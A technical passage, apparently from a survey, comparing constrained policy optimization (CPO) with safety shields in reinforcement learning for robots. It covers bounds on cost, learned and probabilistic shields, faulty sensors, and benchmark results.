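ProSh, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also introduced in 2025, relies on a backup critic instead of a model of the environment. The critic is a network that estimates the lowest expected future cost the robot could achieve after each action. The robot has a cost budget, which starts at the limit d. Its policy proposes a probability and a budget for each action. If the average proposed budget is more than the robot has left, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates safest.

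Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5, a dangerous action has an expected cost of 1, and a safe action has an expected cost of 0. If the policy proposes the dangerous action with probability 0.8, the shield lowers this to 0.5. A classic shield would forbid the action, even though taking it half the time meets the limit and earns more reward.

Although this filter acts at every step, its guarantee concerns an average. The theorem says that a shielded policy's expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus

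2γ_cΔ_b/(1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs and Δ_b is the critic's largest error for any state and action. A remark in the paper gives the slack as γ_cΔ_b/(1 − γ_c), but the proof in its appendix supports the factor of 2. At γ_c = 0.995, the value in the experiments, a critic error of 0.05 makes the slack 19.9. That is about twice the cost limit of 10 in most of the tasks, and even the formula in the remark gives 9.95.

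The slack has one factor of 1/(1 − γ_c), while CPO's has two. The designer can offset this slack by starting with a smaller budget, but with a limit of 10 this works only if the critic's error is below about 0.025 at every state. As with CPO's ε_C, no one can check this at every state in a continuous environment. The error is probably largest at the start of training, when the critic has learned almost nothing.

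Exploration adds another term. If the robot replaces a fraction ξ of its shielded actions with arbitrary ones, the bound on its expected cost rises by

ξc_max/[(1 − γ_c)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ_c)],

where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. With c_max = 1, replacing just 1 percent of actions adds about 134. The program that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran adds a little noise to every action, which isn't the same as replacing a few actions completely, so this theorem doesn't closely describe their experiments.

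### Learning from accidents

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), the robot starts with no safety knowledge. Whenever it makes a catastrophic mistake, the shield records the state and action in a table and blocks that action in that state from then on. The robot therefore never repeats a mistake, but the shield can't prevent it from making each one the first time.

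In the grid with the working belt, four moves lead to disaster, so the robot could have at most four accidents. In a larger environment, the limit may be too high to be useful. Shperberg and colleagues tested their method on a grid where lava can appear in about 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements, and they treated each arrangement as a separate source of mistakes. The agent soon stopped making common mistakes, but it could always make a new one in a rare arrangement.

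The method requires discrete states, enough memory for the table, and a way to identify the action that caused each accident. The last is the hardest requirement to meet. If the robot steps east from T1, it reaches the hazard two steps later, from T3. Recording the action it took in T3 would be useless, because every action there leads to the hazard. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backward to find the point of no return, or having experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

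Sharing the table reduces the number of accidents. When ten agents used one shield, a mistake by any of them protected the rest from repeating it, and they converged to the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate shields. A neural network could replace the table and recognize similar dangers in advance, but it could also forget earlier ones, so the robot might repeat a mistake.

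### Wrong models and faulty sensors

A shield gives no protection against events missing from its model, and the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues can make matters worse when one occurs. If the sensors register something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won. In their tank example, if a leak makes the water level drop faster than the model permits, the shield then allows every later action. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only environments that fit the model, but an engineer would probably want the mismatch to trigger a shutdown.

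One remedy is to make the model more pessimistic. If the tank might leak, the designer can model a larger outflow, and the shield will keep more water in reserve. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a model is their method's main drawback, but they consider it unavoidable because, when safety depends on the state of the environment, unsafe actions can't be identified without a model before the robot tries them.

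A shield can fail because of faulty sensors even when its model is perfect. Suppose the robot is in T1 but its sensors report B1. Moving east is safe from B1, so the shield allows it, and the robot steps onto the belt. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem in their test on the Atari game Seaquest because the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. A physical robot can't read its true state directly.

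If the designer knows how wrong the sensors can be, the shield can consider every state that fits the readings and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A robot that can't tell T1 from B1 could still go south, which takes it to B1 or leaves it there. With more uncertainty, there may be no action that is safe in every possible state.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a learned summary of past observations and actions instead. They prove that if their model predicts the next summary accurately, it predicts the next true state at least as accurately. The theorem assumes that the summary contains everything the history reveals about the current state, and it can't help when the history doesn't reveal the danger.

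### When no safe action is left

With the classic shield, the robot always has a safe action as long as the theorem's conditions hold. If the robot starts outside the winning region or the model is wrong, every action may be unsafe, and the shield still has to let one through.

Shperberg and colleagues switch to a default policy in this case. ProSh takes the action with the lowest estimated cost and gives it the whole remaining budget. Approximate model-based shielding relies on its backup policy. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) say that the robot stays safe after the backup policy takes over, provided this policy has converged. The backup policy has not yet converged early in training.

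These fallbacks may reduce the harm, but they can't restore a guarantee. A dependable fallback usually has to come from outside the learning process. A car on an empty road has a safe action in nearly every state because it can always brake to a stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

### Lost reward from blocked actions

A pessimistic model makes a shield safer but can also make it too strict to be useful. If the model allows a hazard to appear in any cell at any time, the winning region is empty. The proof that the classic shield interferes as little as possible takes the model as given, so the designer has to refine the model or accept some risk.

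*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed accepting small short-term risks so the robot could explore more efficiently, and adjusting the shield if it proved too strict. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, this approach led to fewer violations and better performance than learning without a shield. However, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say it has no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice, so they bound the total risk of an episode.

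Blocking actions doesn't always reduce the reward. In the tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster, because they spent less time on failures. But in a grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for corrections.

A shield can also conflict with the policy it protects. In Safety Gym, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the policy kept heading for the goal through a hazard while the shield kept braking, so the robot made no progress along a safe route. To address this, they included predicted costs in the policy's training, using three different methods.

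This didn't fully remove the trade-off. On the easier Point goal task, the three shielded versions averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations in a million steps, compared with 24,996 for the same learner with a Lagrangian penalty instead of a shield. Their average return was about 18, and the penalty method's was 19. On the harder task, with 1.5 million steps, the shields reduced violations from about 52,000 to 30,000, but the return fell from about 16 to 10.

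## Per-update and per-step guarantees compared

CPO's bound and the classic shield's theorem both concern safety during training, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | CPO's per-update guarantee | Classic shield's per-step guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Each policy that an ordinary update produces | Each action taken and each state visited |
| What it averages over | All the runs a policy could produce, with later costs discounted | Nothing |
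| When it begins | After the first update that has a solution | At the first step, if the robot starts in the winning region |
| What it needs beforehand | A cost signal and a limit; in theory, exact cost advantages | A safety rule, a model of every event that affects safety, and reliable sensors |
| What happens if a premise fails | The cost may exceed the bound, and later batches can reveal the excess | The robot may break the rule any number of times, with no built-in correction |

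### Where one guarantee implies the other

Under a perfect shield, every policy has an expected cost of zero and meets any limit, however the learner updates it. But the shield's rule has to cover everything that incurs a cost. In Safety Gym, a shield that only kept the robot out of hazards would not prevent the cost of hitting vases.

Meeting a limit on average cost guarantees that every step is safe only when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that unsafe steps have zero probability. A positive limit never rules out a particular unsafe act. If the act adds at most K to an episode's cost, an otherwise safe policy can commit it in a fraction d/K of episodes and still meet the limit d.

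A limit on the average cost restricts how often an episode can go very badly. By Markov's inequality, if the limit is d, the share of episodes with a cost of k or more is at most d/k. With a limit of 25, at most 5 percent of episodes can have 500 or more unsafe steps. For episodes with at least one unsafe step, the bound is 25, which restricts nothing because a share can't exceed 1. The robot could therefore enter a hazard in every episode, and a run of 10 million steps can contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still stay within the limit.

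### From cost limits to chances of catastrophe

If a catastrophe costs 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. A limit of 0.001 per episode then allows an expected 10 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes. If every policy uses the limit in full and the episodes are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in those 10,000 episodes is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

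The table extends this calculation to stricter limits, for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The last column gives the number of catastrophe-free test episodes needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fixed policy meets the limit.

| Chance per episode | Chance per step | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one | Test episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
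| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 1% | 3 million |

Discounting makes a cost limit even weaker against late catastrophes. At γ = 0.995, a catastrophe with a cost of 1 at step 1,000 adds only 0.0067 to the discounted cost. A discounted limit of 0.001 would therefore permit a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe at that step.

The last row also applies to an imperfect shield. To keep the chance of any failure in 10 million steps below 1 percent, the shield's failure rate has to be about 10⁻⁹ per step. This rate is enough even if failures aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the expected number of failures.

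In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build this kind of accounting into a shield of the same name, which sets a risk budget for each step. The shield allows the learner's action only if the chance of an eventual violation is within that budget, assuming a backup policy takes over from the next step. Otherwise the backup policy acts immediately. According to their theorem, the total risk stays within a chosen limit if the budgets add up to no more than that limit. Dividing a 1 percent limit equally over 10 million steps gives a budget of 10⁻⁹ per step.

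However, the theorem leaves out the backup policy's own risk at the start, which has to be added to the budgets. Under the theorem's conditions, the total risk can therefore be almost twice the intended limit. Suppose the limit is 2 percent over two steps, with a budget of 1 percent for each. In the first step, every action has a 1.9 percent risk, so the backup policy takes over with that risk. In the second step, the backup policy would have no risk, but the learner proposes an action with a 0.9 percent risk, which is within budget. The total is about 2.8 percent.

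When the shield has to learn its model from data, small budgets require a very large amount of data. RECREG's guarantee requires the robot to try every action in every state a number of times proportional to (H/ε)² multiplied by the number of states. Here H is the number of steps within which any danger shows up, and ε must be smaller than the budget for one step. With H = 30 and ε = 10⁻⁹, (H/ε)² alone is about 10²¹, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ realistically requires the designer to have a model in advance.

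Published shields are often designed for much weaker guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per step on a simulated hopping robot. This guarantees that a 1,000-step episode is safe with 90 percent probability. Over 10,000 such episodes, the guarantee allows an expected 1,000 failures.

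### Early training and failed premises

Unlike a classic shield, CPO offers no protection during the first batch, because its initial policy controls the robot until the first update.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares four constrained methods on a humanoid robot with a speed limit. All four met the cost budget at the end of training, but only FOCOPS, a relative of CPO, stayed within it throughout. P3O had the highest cumulative violation on all but one CRAX task, but the lowest cost regret on six of eight tasks in the experiments by Milosevic and colleagues. The ranking of methods during training can therefore differ between benchmarks.

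Shields that learn their models lose much of their early advantage. Goodall's shield uses Gaussian processes, which predict the robot's next state and how uncertain that prediction is. Early in training, before these predictions were well calibrated, the shielded robot violated its constraints. The safety theorem assumes calibrated predictions, so it doesn't cover this period.

CPO can learn from accidents, but a classic shield can't. If CPO underestimates a policy's cost and the robot does some damage, the next batch of data includes the damage and a later update can respond. This is valuable when the harm is a scratch, but it helps little if the first accident destroys the robot. If a classic shield's model omits an event, the shield can allow the same dangerous action every time that event occurs.

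A designer can add a monitor that checks the model while the robot runs. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for the submarine in the Atari game Seaquest. The original shield assumes oxygen runs out at a fixed rate. If the monitor detects a faster rate, a more cautious shield replaces the original one.

The replacement shield may come too late. Suppose the submarine needs 20 steps to surface and normally uses one unit of oxygen per step. The original shield can let it stay down until 20 units remain. If consumption doubles, surfacing takes 40 units, so the new shield can save the submarine only if at least 40 units remain at the switch.

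### CPO and shields on the same tasks

None of the available comparisons gives CPO and a shield the same learner, data and prior knowledge, as an ideal experiment would, and some of the best-known results for shields don't include CPO. In Safety Gym, for example, Goodall and Belardinelli used a Lagrangian penalty method as their baseline. On the Car goal task, the three shielded versions had 11,423 to 14,500 violations in a million steps, compared with 28,639 for the penalty method. But the penalty method earned a higher return, 11.2 compared with 5.9 to 8.9.

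Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested CPO against their probabilistic shield on six small tasks. In one, a media server may fill its buffer at the fast rate in at most 20 of 40 steps. The others are a version of Pac-Man and grids with bombs or lava. They calculated the shield from the exact probabilities of all events that affect safety, while CPO had to learn from experience. PPO with the shield stayed within the allowed risk throughout training on every task. CPO seemed to learn the constraints but did much worse on reward.

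Training lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps, which probably put CPO at a disadvantage. With the batches of 30,000 steps that Ray and colleagues used, CPO wouldn't complete one update in the shortest runs. Smaller batches would allow more updates but make the cost estimates noisier. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that CPO may converge slowly when the safety requirement is very restrictive, so its reward might improve with more training.

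The comparison between CPO and ProSh is fairer in one respect, because neither method starts with a model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran ProSh and CPO three times on each of six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with cost limits of 10 or 5.

- On two speed-limit tasks, ProSh stayed under the limit throughout training and CPO did not. ProSh earned more reward on one task and about the same on the other.
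- On two circle tasks, ProSh stayed under the limit after a short initial period, while CPO exceeded it. CPO's reward was about the same for the Point robot and very slightly higher for the Car.
- On two goal tasks, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but its variation between runs extended above it. CPO violated the limit even after long training and earned more reward.

ProSh builds on TD3, which reuses stored experience, whereas CPO discards each batch after an update. Some of ProSh's advantage may therefore come from TD3 rather than from the filter. But TD3 with a Lagrangian penalty was unsafe on most of the tasks, which suggests that the filter matters too. These results show lower average costs, but they don't show that every step was safe.

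Goodall gives the most detailed numbers comparing CPO with a shield. The shield starts with a hand-designed backup controller and a region where that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. CPO has neither, and Goodall acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair to CPO. The table shows end-of-training results for six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Shield: return | Shield: safety | CPO: return | CPO: safety |
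|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 100% | 152 | 98.0% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 | 100% | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Drive around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Drive along a road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 100% | 22.9 | 97.4% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 100% | 1,005 | 97.6% |

A policy that is safe in 97.6 percent of episodes would fail in about 240 of every 10,000. That would be unacceptable if each failure destroyed the robot, but it doesn't necessarily mean CPO is working incorrectly. When its cost limit is above zero, CPO is designed to allow some violations in exchange for reward. On the target-speed task, it earned five times as much reward as the shielded learner while failing in 2 percent of episodes.

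The backup controller produced the hopping robot's perfect record. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The return of 1,000 is only what the robot gets for staying upright for 1,000 steps. CPO's return was hardly any higher, so its robot can't have made much progress either.

Goodall and Belardinelli compare RECREG with CPO and other baselines on grid worlds and control problems small enough to store in tables. They report that RECREG reached the required safety probability on almost all of these problems, with shortfalls mostly in larger state spaces. CPO and the other baselines were less consistent and often gave up reward to meet the constraint. These scores cover only the last 100 episodes of each run, so they leave out the early period, when a learned shield is weakest.

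One of RECREG's modes uses exact transition probabilities, as the probabilistic shield does. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two on four tasks, and RECREG earned more reward on all four. Policies are harder to optimize under the probabilistic shield because the learner must choose safety levels. Each method fell slightly below its required safety on one task, at 95.1 percent instead of 96 and at 98.5 percent instead of 99. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

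*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) uses a correction controller to override the unsafe actions of a simple learner that ignores safety, and compares this with CPO under a discounted cost limit of 0.01. CPO found a safe policy sooner, after 100 to 150 episodes, but had some violations along the way, and its final policy took about 80 steps to finish the task. The corrected learner had no violations and converged about as fast as the same learner without corrections, which needed around 400 episodes to get down to about 50 steps.

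### The best case for each approach

CPO is most useful when costs are frequent, tolerable and meaningful as an average, and nobody has a usable model. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) comes close to this case. A simulated robot hand has to move an object while respecting a boundary. CPO averaged fewer violations during training than TRPO with or without a penalty, at all three strengths of the boundary constraint. CPO needed more data, but every method eventually succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

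A classic shield for this hand would need an accurate model of how the fingers and the object move on contact, which is hard to build. CPO needs only a count of violations, which is easy to measure when violations are frequent. If episodes average 25 violations with a standard deviation of 5, a batch of 30 episodes measures the average to within about 1.5. Forbidding every violation might also prevent the hand from learning to grip, with little benefit if a violation only wears down a rubber fingertip.

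A shield is most useful against rare, irreversible harm in a situation the designer understands well. Suppose a robot arm must never move while a person is within reach, and a reliable sensor detects anyone who comes near. The designer can calculate the arm's stopping distance without a model of the assembly task, so the shield can work from the first day, before any accident has happened. CPO learns about danger from recorded costs, so before the first accident its data would contain no evidence that moving near people is dangerous.

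### A constrained learner under a shield

Many machines have both kinds of cost. A factory arm, for example, could use a shield to avoid hitting people and a constrained learner to limit wear on its joints. The designer must then decide what the learner should record when the shield blocks an action, because this choice affects all the learner's later cost estimates.

If the learner records only the harm that actually occurs, a perfect shield removes all information about danger. In the two-state example, suppose a shield stops the robot from touching the hazard. The recorded cost is then zero whether the robot tries to touch it 10 percent or 90 percent of the time. So every cost advantage is zero, the cost limit never restricts an update, and CPO takes the same steps as TRPO. The resulting policy is safe only while the shield remains in place. Goodall ran the learned policy without its shield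 and found that it was still unsafe at the end of training, even though the shielded system had no violations.

A filter that operates only after training leaves training unprotected. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes a simulated tutoring system that can raise student engagement by breaking teaching constraints. With a filter only at evaluation, the learner violated the constraints in nearly every training episode, just as it did without a filter. A constrained learner brought violations close to zero after an initial period. Its return fell from 0.999 to 0.600, about what the theory predicts for a safe policy in this environment.

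A designer can preserve the information by assigning a cost of 1 to each blocked proposal. With a limit of 25, the shield may then intervene up to 25 times per episode on average. If the shield is sound, an error in CPO's estimates leads to more interventions but no accidents. The slack in Proposition 2 would still be large, but it would no longer measure harm.

*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) discusses a robot arm whose shield intervened about 70 percent of the time when the policy and the shield trained as adversaries. It also proves that interventions fall to zero if the learner reaches the best policy that always stays within the allowed set. This result follows almost directly from the definition of such a policy. Keeping expected cost below a positive limit would not guarantee zero interventions.

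For imperfect learners, the same work bounds the share of steps on which the shield intervenes by a constant times the average distance between the proposed actions and the allowed set. This bound can't hold in general, because a learner whose proposals are all barely outside the set triggers the shield every time, even though the average distance is almost zero.

CPO also needs a correct record of whether the policy or the shield chose each action. Suppose the policy proposes north with probability 0.8 and south with probability 0.2, and the shield changes every north to south, so the robot always goes south. If the data contain only the executed actions, CPO will treat each one as a choice the policy makes 20 percent of the time. When it evaluates a new policy that proposes south 40 percent of the time, it will give every step a weight of 2, although the weights should average 1.

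Recording the proposed actions avoids this error. The shield then counts as part of the environment, and Proposition 2 applies to the combined system as long as the shield doesn't change. If the shield is still learning, the environment changes between updates and the old cost advantages no longer describe it.

But the learner may then keep proposing dangerous actions, because it gets credit for their safe replacements. RECREG instead gives each blocked action a value of zero in the learner's reward estimates. This works when rewards are never negative, as the convergence proof assumes. With negative rewards, zero could make the blocked action look like the best choice. The media-streaming test doesn't meet the proof's assumption, since RECREG's average return there was about −21.

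Goodall and Belardinelli included predicted costs in Safety Gym training in three ways. The simplest subtracts a multiple of the predicted future cost from the return. Another also reduces the influence of simulated runs that break the safety rule, so the learner gets little credit for rewards earned that way. In longer training runs of 10 million steps, the simplest version appeared to diverge, while the other shielded versions remained more stable.

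A shield's cost estimates may also be unsuitable for a constrained learner. In their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli trained the cost networks to treat the first violation as the end of the run. This works for a shield that only has to predict whether any violation is coming. But a learner with a limit of 25 needs an estimate of the total cost, and these networks would assign a run with 25 violations no higher cost than a run with one.

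Filtering also reduces the data available about dangerous situations. ProSh's backup critic, for example, needs data from the backup policy in control, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues alternate normal episodes with episodes in which the backup policy takes over partway through. Goodall trains the policy without the shield on simulated runs inside the learned model. Each run stops at its first violation, with no further reward, so the policy can learn from violations without causing them on the real robot.
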